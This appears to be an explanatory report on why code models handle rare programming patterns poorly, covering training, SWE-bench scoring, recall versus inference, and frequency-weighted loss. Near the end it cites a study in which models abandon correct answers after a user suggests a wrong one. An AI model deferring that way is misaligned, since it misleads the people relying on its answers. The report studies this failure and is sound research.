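# Why language models fail unpredictably on programming tasks that resemble rare training cases

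## How code models are trained and tested, and what makes a task rare

A code model is a large language model that writes, edits and explains software. Programmers use these models through chat windows, code editors and command-line tools such as Claude Code. The best models now fix nearly all the bugs in a standard test drawn from well-known open-source projects, but it is harder to predict where they will fail. A model that fixes an obscure bug in a large web framework may misuse a company's small in-house library that a new employee would learn in an afternoon.

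Training seems to explain part of why language models do better on some programming tasks than others. A pattern, in this report, is a recurring way of solving a kind of programming problem, together with its usual names, interfaces and steps. Models tend to do well on tasks whose pattern appeared often in their training data, and worse on tasks whose pattern was rare. The strength of this tendency depends a good deal on how developers build the models and how researchers grade them.

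### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the developer takes a very large body of text and code, cuts it into tokens (short chunks of characters, often a word or part of one) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that came next. The model gets no separate lessons on loops or closing files, and learns about them only because doing so helps it predict the next token.

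The code comes mostly from public repositories, the project folders that programmers share on sites such as GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early OpenAI code model trained on Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories, which came to 159 gigabytes after filtering. Training sets have since grown much larger. Even a fairly small model from the software company JetBrains was trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026). Code made up 23% of the mixture at the start of training and 59% at the end, and training went through the raw public code three times.

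A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably do what someone asks, which post-training is meant to fix. Developers usually begin with demonstrations, such as sample conversations and recorded coding sessions, which the model learns to imitate. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a program scores them, and the algorithm makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For code, the scorer is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code and check what it does. Kojic and colleagues, for instance, set the reward on their own coding tasks to the fraction of tests that passed. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large open model on 1,700 tasks. They also rewarded the fraction of checks passed, but on repository tasks they set the reward to zero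 if the attempt broke anything that had worked before.

Tasks of this kind take a lot of work to write by hand, so developers build them in bulk. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, start from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Their pipeline splits an accepted change into the fix and its tests, rolls the project back to its state before the fix, and checks that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), training on such tasks raised one mid-sized model's score from about 32% to 42% on a multilingual bug-fixing benchmark. Only projects that are public, have tests and build automatically can supply tasks this way, so this kind of post-training mostly gives a model more practice in areas where pretraining had already given it plenty.

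### From a single answer to a coding agent

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on its own, without letting it run code or look anything up. It received a function's name and a short description and wrote the body. It solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when the researchers drew 100 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them worked.

A coding agent is a model inside a harness (often called a "scaffold"), which is software that lets the model act on a computer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model issues a command, the harness runs it in an isolated environment and returns the output, and the two repeat this until the model submits its work. An agent can therefore read the source code of a library that was absent from its training data, run a program that uses it, hit an error and try again. This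 makes rarity less of a handicap for an agent than for a model without a harness, at least when the repository contains the missing information, though the agent may still use that information badly.

Harnesses differ in how much they leave to the model. Among those in *Pairing Matters* (2026), mini-SWE-agent provides only a command line, while SWE-agent adds special tools for inspecting and editing files. Agentless follows a fixed sequence (find the fault, write a repair, validate it) and takes no commands from the model. The choice of harness can change a model's score greatly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites scores for GPT-4 on one set of bug-fixing tasks ranging from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in a better one. GPT-4's training data was the same in both cases, so an agent's failure on an unusual task is weak evidence of a gap in training unless the harness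 stays fixed.

### How researchers score a task

The standard repository task comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Its most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that human programmers screened for fairness. In each task, the agent gets the issue (the original bug report) and the codebase as it stood just before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

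The agent cannot see the tests or the gold patch, which is the fix a human originally wrote. Some tests fail on the broken code and should pass after a correct repair ("fail-to-pass"). Others already pass and should keep passing ("pass-to-pass"), which catches repairs that break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from fitting its code to them, but it can also make a task unfair. In OpenAI's example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue described a function that ignored its `copy` argument. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read. An agent that passes such a test has more likely seen the answer in training than worked it out. OpenAI's reviewers rejected 68.3% of the tasks they examined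 because of this and similar faults, though they admitted they had probably been too strict.

Researchers report results as pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, or as pass@k, the share solved in at least one of k attempts. Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n (they used 200), counted the c attempts that passed, and computed for each task

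pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. If 20 of 200 attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is about 0.66. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A high pass@10 is of use only to someone who can tell which of the ten attempts works, and Brand and Denain accordingly treat pass@1 as closer to what a user of a coding tool experiences.

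The leading models have little left to gain on SWE-bench Verified. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists GPT-5.6-sol at 96.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark that also tests repairs to existing repositories, the same table lists them at 64.6% and 79.2%. Their nearly identical scores on Verified did not predict this gap of almost 15 points. Brand and Denain had already warned against reading too much into Verified. Nearly half of its tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and models have very likely trained on all twelve of its codebases.

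### Familiar, rare and the long tail

A pattern is rare for a model if its training data contains few examples of it. Training data covers programming languages very unevenly. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on an open code model, lists about 12.9 million Python files after filtering, but only 3,688 for Racket, a language popular in teaching, and 968 for the logic language Prolog. Newer collections are much larger but not much more even. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* covers 224 million GitHub repositories in 770 languages, and Hugging Face cautions that C, JavaScript and Python are "heavily overrepresented relative to niche languages".

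Patterns are also unevenly distributed within a single language. In Python, a modest number recur constantly, while a huge number, called the long tail, appear only a handful of times each. Any one pattern in the long tail hardly matters, but there are so many that a working programmer runs into some of them all the time.

A task can be rare in at least four ways, each of which can occur without the others. The language may be rare, as with Prolog. The library may be obscure, private or new. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that a model trained on a 2023 snapshot of GitHub has seen none of the frameworks that appeared afterwards. The codebase may have its own conventions for naming, error handling or what counts as finished. And, as the Qwen Team note, the real intent behind a pull request may depend on a project's history or on offline discussions, which the written task leaves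 out.

Finally, the line of reasoning can be rare even when everything else about a task is ordinary. Codex had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations, even though the tasks needed only plain Python. It is hard to say whether rarity was the cause, because a longer chain is both harder to follow and less likely to have appeared in the training data.

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that downloads a page and gives up if the server stays silent for five seconds. With Requests, a very popular Python library, the right line is `requests.get(url, timeout=5)`, because Requests counts in seconds. Public code is full of that call. A programmer at another company asks for the same thing using an in-house library, `corpnet`, whose `get` function also takes a `timeout` but counts in milliseconds. The right line is now `corpnet.get(url, timeout=5000)`. A model that carries over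 the popular pattern will write `timeout=5`, and almost every download will fail after five milliseconds. Tests might not catch the mistake, because programmers often replace the network with a stand-in that responds instantly. The two requests read almost the same, and a human would call them equally easy. An agent can discover the difference by reading the `corpnet` source, but something has to prompt it to look there.

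### Estimating rarity from outside

Whether a pattern is rare depends on the model's training data, which outsiders seldom see for the leading models. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 was trained on a "proprietary mix" of public internet data, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on disclosure, found them most secretive about training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though the newer edition also added indicators and companies.

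Disclosure laws have helped only a little. California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Orr explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026). In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could not find one from any leading developer, as they report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. At least one has appeared since, for Claude Opus 5. In it, Anthropic (2026) states that its crawlers may meet "most forms of publicly available online data", which is too general to show how many Prolog files the model saw.

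So researchers use proxies, such as counting repositories or files on GitHub, or searching an open dataset and assuming that the model's own data looked similar. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), a study of whether models prefer buggy or corrected code, uses *The Stack v2*, the predecessor of Hugging Face's current collection, as its proxy. The assumption of similarity is shaky because developers change the mix of training data. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) raises the share of Python above its natural level and lowers Dart, Scala and Lua. Kojic and colleagues trained their model on some datasets as many as four times, and added synthetic code that appears in no public count. A proxy is probably reliable for judging whether Python is more familiar to a model than Prolog, but much less so for judging whether one Python library is twice as familiar as another.

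### Three senses of "unpredictable"

When people call the failures of code models unpredictable, they may mean that the models succeed unevenly on tasks that humans find about equally hard. Chen and colleagues give three problems from their test set, each of which a competent programmer would solve in a few lines. Codex had a 0.9 chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, a 0.17 chance of summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.005 chance of undoing a simple scrambling of letters, even though it was shown the scrambling code.

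It is hard to judge, though, whether tasks are equally difficult for humans. Annotators estimated that 39% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes. Brand and Denain report that when the evaluation group METR had engineers fix four of those, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Some of the apparent unevenness in models may be error in the human ratings.

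Unpredictable failure can also mean that harmless changes affect whether a model succeeds. A model that had succeeded may fail after someone rewords the request or renames a variable from `customers` to `c17`. These changes affect how closely the text resembles the model's training code, but not what the program does. Such failures are therefore especially useful for telling whether a model is reusing known patterns or inferring something new.

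Results can also differ between runs of the same model on the same problem, because a model normally picks each token partly at random from the probabilities it has computed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, so the model was not the only cause of the failures.

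A single average score mixes these things together. A model could score 60% on pass@1 by always solving the same 60% of tasks, or by having a 60% chance on every task. In the first case, a user could in principle learn which tasks to give the model. In the second, every task is equally likely to fail, so the user can only try again and needs tests good enough to tell a working attempt from a broken one.

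## Reusing known patterns and inferring something new

A user can learn which tasks to give a model only if its successes follow some rule. If the model mostly reuses patterns from its training data, the user should expect trouble with unusual code. If it can work out new answers, its success depends less on how unusual the code is than on how hard the reasoning is and whether the model has the facts it needs. Researchers have argued for years over which description fits, partly because they use the same words for different things.

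### Recall, recombination and new inference

Recall means reproducing a solution, or specific details of one, from the training data. A model asked for a fast inverse square root in C may write the well-known routine from the video game Quake III, including the constant `0x5f3759df`. The request doesn't determine that number, and slightly different ones work about as well, so it almost certainly came from the training data.

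Recombination means solving a task by adapting or joining patterns from the training data. Suppose a programmer wants a script that reads addresses from a spreadsheet, looks each one up on a web service, waits longer after each refused request and saves the results in a database. Perhaps nobody has published that exact script, but public code has many examples of each part.

A model infers something new when it solves a task using a step that its training data did not supply and that it worked out from the rules or evidence at hand. For example, an in-house library called `corpnet` might measure its timeouts in "ticks" of 40 milliseconds. An agent that read the source code and wrote `timeout=125` for five seconds would have worked out a number that it could not have copied from public code.

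One could fairly object that converting units is itself a very familiar pattern, and that the agent only applied it to new numbers. This objection applies to almost any example, because most solutions break down into familiar steps if the steps are small enough. It is harder to determine whether the choice and order of the steps also came from training.

Experiments can still partly distinguish recall from recombination. A researcher can change a well-known task so that the published answer is wrong but its parts are still useful, for instance by asking for a textbook sorting routine that puts tied items in reverse order. A model that relies on recall will tend to write the textbook version anyway. Arbitrary details in the output also suggest recall, like the exact wording of the deprecation warning in OpenAI's scikit-learn example.

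To distinguish recombination from new inference, a researcher needs a task that no familiar combination solves and a prompt that supplies the rules for the right answer. The researcher can then make the rules less familiar without adding reasoning steps. The model is probably using the rules if its accuracy stays steady, and was probably relying on familiar combinations if its accuracy drops. Tests in esoteric programming languages apply this idea to whole programs.

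Dates help to separate recall from new inference, since a model cannot recall a solution that did not exist when its training ended, but it can be hard to establish that no solution existed. In 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the person who runs the website listing those problems replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers, which is lookup rather than recall, but this was mistaken for new inference until someone checked the literature.

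### What "interpolation" means

People who think models mostly reuse patterns often say that they "only interpolate". In geometry, a new point x counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N, which means that it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and all the λᵢ adding up to 1

Extrapolation means going outside the convex hull of the data points. On a line, the hull is the stretch between the smallest and largest points. On a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points.

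By this definition, modern networks almost never interpolate, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. A point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has a great many directions. They cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. As a rough guide, that threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10²⁷ for 200.

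Balestriero and his co-authors tested whether a trained image network interpolates among its own internal descriptions of the data, which are tidier than raw pixels. The network describes each picture with 512 numbers. They picked some of these numbers at random and checked how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. For ImageNet, a large photo collection, the share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. They concluded that extrapolation in this sense is normal and tells us little about how well a model will do on new data.

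It does not follow that the networks were reasoning. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image from a standard set of small photographs lay outside the convex hull of the training set, but none was very far outside. Such images can still look a lot like the training images. The boundaries that a classifier learns between categories inside the hull continue a short way beyond it, and that may be all it needs to classify them.

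The geometric definition of interpolation fits code even less well. The halfway point between two programs is usually not a program, so code has a convex hull only after someone represents it as numbers, and the hull's shape depends on the representation. The convex-hull objection therefore refutes "models only interpolate" as a literal claim, but most people who say this mean that models adapt and combine what they have seen. "Recombination" is a better word for that because it implies nothing about geometry.

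### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone shows little about a system's intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can produce as much skill as they like. He proposes looking at how the system acquired its skill, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system rates higher if it masters a wider range of tasks that differ more from what it has met before, with less prior knowledge and less experience.

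Suppose two models use `corpnet` correctly, one after training on ten thousand examples of `corpnet` code and the other after reading a page of documentation. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally, but Chollet's measure would rate the second much higher. The second model is also more useful to a company whose library will change next month.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developer too. This distinction matters for coding agents because developers now train them on many repair tasks built from public pull requests. A benchmark bug may be new to the model but of a kind the developer spent months preparing it for.

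To measure this sort of efficiency, Chollet created ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that rely on very little acquired knowledge. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment and compares how many actions it needs to solve it with how many a human needs on first seeing it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

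Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it is the whole of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Someone who just wants a working script also has little reason to care how the model learned to write it. Chollet agrees that task scores are adequate when people only want the system to do the specified task. They are less adequate when the system has to handle situations its creators did not plan for, which often include rare programming tasks.

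### Where the main positions stand

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long held that learning from data alone is not enough. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he thinks robust AI needs systematic ways of composing parts into wholes, and that purely data-driven systems face fundamental limits in achieving this. For code, the best argument for this side is probably its simplicity. There is so much public code that recombining it could cover nearly all everyday programming, so success there needs no further explanation. Reuse would also explain why Codex could add one to every number in a list but almost never undo a simple scrambling of letters.

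In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus called this "clearly impressive" but urged scepticism, and relayed Cal Newport's point that OpenAI had tuned the model for long written reasoning. This tuning limits what we can conclude from the result about language models in general, but it does not explain where the disproof came from.

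Others see much more than retrieval. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he expects that mathematicians who understood those ideas could do many new things with them. He was describing the papers, not the model's inner workings, but if the ideas are new, the model did not simply recall them.

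There is also reason to expect training to produce general procedures, because they take far less storage than remembering each case. A network that has learned to trace what a loop does can predict the output of millions of programs, including ones it has never seen. This argument is strongest for operations that are common across programs, like loops, and weakest for the conventions of a single obscure library, where a general procedure would replace only a few remembered cases. Reinforcement learning may add procedures that no demonstration contained.

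A third group treats the boundary as a matter of degree. Chollet's 2019 scale runs from no generalization, through "local" (new examples of a known task) and "broad" (unforeseen situations within a wide category of tasks), to "extreme" (entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones). At the time, he thought even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. Today's coding agents seem to have at least some of it within software, since they repair bugs in repositories they have never seen.

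The mathematician Terence Tao divides the field differently. In his vision of "big mathematics", humans do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical grunt work, according to a June 2026 IEEE Spectrum article that Willison (2026) quotes. Some of the results that came out four months later are hard to fit into that division.

The evidence best fits the view that the difference between reusing known patterns and inferring something new is a matter of degree. This is also the easiest view to hold, because it rules out very little until someone specifies how far a given model can go beyond known patterns on a given kind of task.

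### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in June 2025, searches for better algorithms. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system keeps a population of programs, and a language model modifies some of the better ones to make new candidates. The evaluator scores these, the system keeps the best, and the process repeats. Some versions keep several separate populations to avoid narrowing the search to one idea too early.

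AlphaEvolve has produced new algorithms and mathematical constructions with proofs of correctness, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science. Recall cannot explain an algorithm that nobody had written before, but it is unclear how much the model itself worked out. If one mutation in a thousand is useful, the evaluator will keep it and discard the rest, so a long series of fairly ordinary recombinations could produce something quite new. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of similar design, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach probably does not depend on one company's models.

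The people using these systems also contribute a good deal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring methods that would steer it towards valid solutions. Most programmers who ask an assistant for a function will not do comparable work.

The factoring of RSA-896 is easier to classify. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, and RSA-896 is an 896-bit number set as a public challenge. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored it with Claude on September 19, 2026. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, and anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer.

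According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The software, CADO-NFS, implements the general number field sieve, already the standard method for numbers of this size. The work did not meaningfully speed up the algorithm itself, according to a summary of Weis's account in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026). *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, describes the year's results as "faster engineering, not a math break".

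The two primes were new, but the work mostly recombined a known algorithm with known techniques for programming GPUs. Recombining known parts can still be hard, and this work was both difficult and valuable.

OpenAI's mathematics release is the hardest of the three to classify. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. 42% came with complete computer-checked proofs.

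Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. These results did not need the huge search that AlphaEvolve relies on.

OpenAI went beyond its standard procedure for one of the most striking results, a proof about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of those zeros has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, which is close to a definition of recombination. Yet Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying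 that no one had imagined proving such a thing without proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

The mathematician Roman Sauer has several times replaced a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that this trick of his, along with two papers that build on it, turned up in the release's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls those solutions "deeply creative", and repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

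If Sauer is right about that, the line between recombination and new inference is blurry for people too. The training data probably contained his trick, but apparently not the observation that it would help with those two problems. If only entirely new techniques count as new inference, there is little of it here or in most published mathematics. But the definition above requires only a step that the training data did not supply, so seeing where an old trick applies can qualify.

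### Showing a capacity and measuring how often it works

These cases show that a model can do more than repeat stored solutions. One correct proof of an open problem is enough to establish this, even if the model fails on later problems. But impressive cases are poor evidence of how often models succeed, because people mostly hear about the successes.

OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 attempted problems, a rate of roughly 9%, or 6% counting only full solutions. That is remarkably high for problems that specialists had failed to solve. But Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, so even within mathematics the rate may depend heavily on which problems are counted. Neither rate is much evidence of how likely a model is to use an unfamiliar logging library correctly.

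A model's chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts (pass@k) can be far higher than its chance of solving it in one (pass@1). If it has a 1% chance of success per attempt, it will succeed at least once in 300 independent attempts about 95% of the time. This helps AlphaEvolve, whose evaluator can find the successful attempt, but not a programmer who accepts the first answer.

Answers in these cases are also much easier to check than most software. Multiplying the two primes shows whether a factorization is right, and a proof checker can show whether a formal proof is valid. Ordinary software usually has only partial tests, which may pass even when the code is wrong, as they could in the `corpnet` example.

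Finally, models fail at many ordinary tasks because they lack a fact that better reasoning would not supply. For example, nobody can deduce from the name `corpnet` that its timeouts are in milliseconds, so a model that could solve a decades-old problem in number theory could still write `timeout=5` for a five-second timeout. An open problem in mathematics, by contrast, normally comes with a precise statement, and its definitions are in the published literature.

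## The theory of why rare patterns are learned poorly

Pretraining lowers a single number, the average error over all the training text, and has no separate goal for rare patterns. Most of the theory about why models handle unusual code badly starts from how that average works.

### Frequency-weighted loss

At each position in the training text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at that position is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, about 0.7 if it gave the right token a 50% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. If we group the text by pattern, the average loss is

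L = Σ p_i · loss_i

where p_i is the share of the training text that follows pattern i, and loss_i is the model's average loss on that pattern.

Suppose that 99.9% of the timeouts in the training data are in seconds and the other 0.1%, from a few obscure libraries, are in milliseconds. A model that assigns the right value a probability of only 1% in the millisecond cases has a loss of 4.6 on them, but eliminating that loss would lower the average loss across all timeouts by only 0.0046. Raising the probability of the right value in the common cases from 95% to 96% would lower the average by about 0.0105, more than twice as much.

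A pattern's weight in the loss matters because capacity, data and training time are limited. If all three were unlimited, the model could minimise the loss on every pattern. A rare pattern also appears in few batches, so the training algorithm makes few adjustments to fit it, and later batches may undo them. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) splits the loss in the same way, into a frequent part and a rare part. It notes that no simple formula gives how much the loss on rare tokens will grow as the loss on frequent ones shrinks, because this also depends on how training unfolds.

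Learning may also be abrupt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that how much a model learns shifts suddenly as the share of knowledge-rich data varies, and that the threshold frequency for learning a fact follows a power law with model size. If the same holds for code, a model could handle one library well but know almost nothing about a slightly less popular one just below the threshold.

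### How a common pattern displaces a similar rare one

A model that has learned the frequencies in its training data assigns higher probability to common patterns. In every base model tested in *FreqBLiMP* (2026), grammatical sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer. Even a perfect predictor would assign rare words lower probability, so this is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when the right answer is rare and resembles a common wrong one.

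Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the rare answer needs. Suppose seconds are 999 times as common as milliseconds, so the odds of milliseconds start at 1 to 999. The prompt then contains a cue, such as a comment or a file name, that points towards milliseconds. The strength of the cue is the number of times more often it accompanies milliseconds than seconds. The rule is

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × strength of the cue

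A cue of 100 to 1 raises the odds from 1/999 to only 100/999, a probability of about 9%. A cue of 10,000 to 1 raises them to 10,000/999, a probability of about 91%.

The second prompt can look much like the first. Two independent cues that each favor the right answer by 100 to 1 together favor it by 10,000 to 1, so one extra comment could raise the probability of the right answer from 9% to 91%. A model that always picks its most likely option would go from always wrong to always right. A model that samples from its probabilities would go from failing about nine runs in ten to about one in ten. The effect is largest when the two answers are almost equally likely. If the rare answer starts at one in a billion, or the documentation is already conclusive, one more comment has almost no effect.

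A 9% probability can be the correct estimate. If the cue favors the rare unit by only 100 to 1, seconds are still more likely to be correct, and a careful person with the same information would also write seconds. The model makes a real error when the prompt makes the correct unit clear, for instance by including the `corpnet` documentation, and the model still gives too much weight to the usual one.

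*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains how that can happen even when a task has exactly one right answer. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In a deterministic task, the first factor should be zero for every wrong output, which would make the second irrelevant. But a trained network only estimates the first factor, and its estimate will usually be slightly above zero for some wrong outputs. The second factor then favours the candidates that are more common as text. The paper uses the formula to describe the problem the network has to solve, and does not assume that the network computes the two factors separately.

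Much simpler learners show a similar bias toward the general pattern. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) simulates a learner that estimates how each verb behaves from the examples it has met. For rare verbs, its estimates stay close to the general pattern, and it needs far more data before they reflect each verb's individual behaviour. This bias is usually sensible for verbs, and for library functions too, since most functions follow the usual conventions, but it leads to errors on the functions that don't.

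### Testing the effect with ciphers and riddles

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which can be solved by a simple procedure that works equally well on any input. One was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

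Given a coded version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". This output is fluent English but shares little with the right answer, as one would expect if the model decoded the letters poorly and filled the gaps with plausible text.

The frequency of the task also mattered. The message about planning used a shift of 12 places. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The model may do worse on rare tasks because it has had less practice at them, so comparisons that keep the task the same and vary only the answer are better evidence that common text displaces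 rare text.

These experiments used plain prompts and had the models answer immediately. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that improbable cases are harder for language models, and noted that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy a good deal. The next question was whether a model trained to reason at length would still show the effect.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same team ran some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The accuracy gap between common and rare versions of a task nearly vanished, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with the letter i into reverse alphabetical order. On acronyms,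 o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one but used far more reasoning tokens on the rare one, so similar accuracy can hide a difference in difficulty.

Researchers do not seem to have repeated these tests on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. The best recent evidence comes from a slightly different test. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

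Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. Human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence for displacement by a familiar pattern, because general weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores. But all nine models answered without extended reasoning, and the problem varied across models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro switching to the literal reading in most of the altered cases.

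Reasoning probably helps most when the model can derive the answer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user suggests a wrong one. In a version of the model Tulu trained by reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering cut this rate from 90% to 1% on arithmetic questions, but only from 96% to 65% on knowledge questions. The experiment did not test how the frequency of a pattern in training affects errors, but a similar difference seems likely for code. Thinking longer should help a model trace an unusual loop, but it cannot supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

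A reasoning model's accuracy also depends on how it starts its reasoning. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), some models trained on the output of stronger ones do too little checking by default on arithmetic with altered rules, even though checking would help. Changing only the first word of their reasoning, say from "Let" to "To", can greatly change its length, structure and accuracy.

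### Facts that appear once or never

A separate line of theory concerns facts that rarely appear in the training data. It starts from a statistical result called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a sample of 1,000 library function calls from public code includes 200 functions that appear exactly once. The chance that the next call is to a function not in the sample is then about 200/1,000, or 20%.

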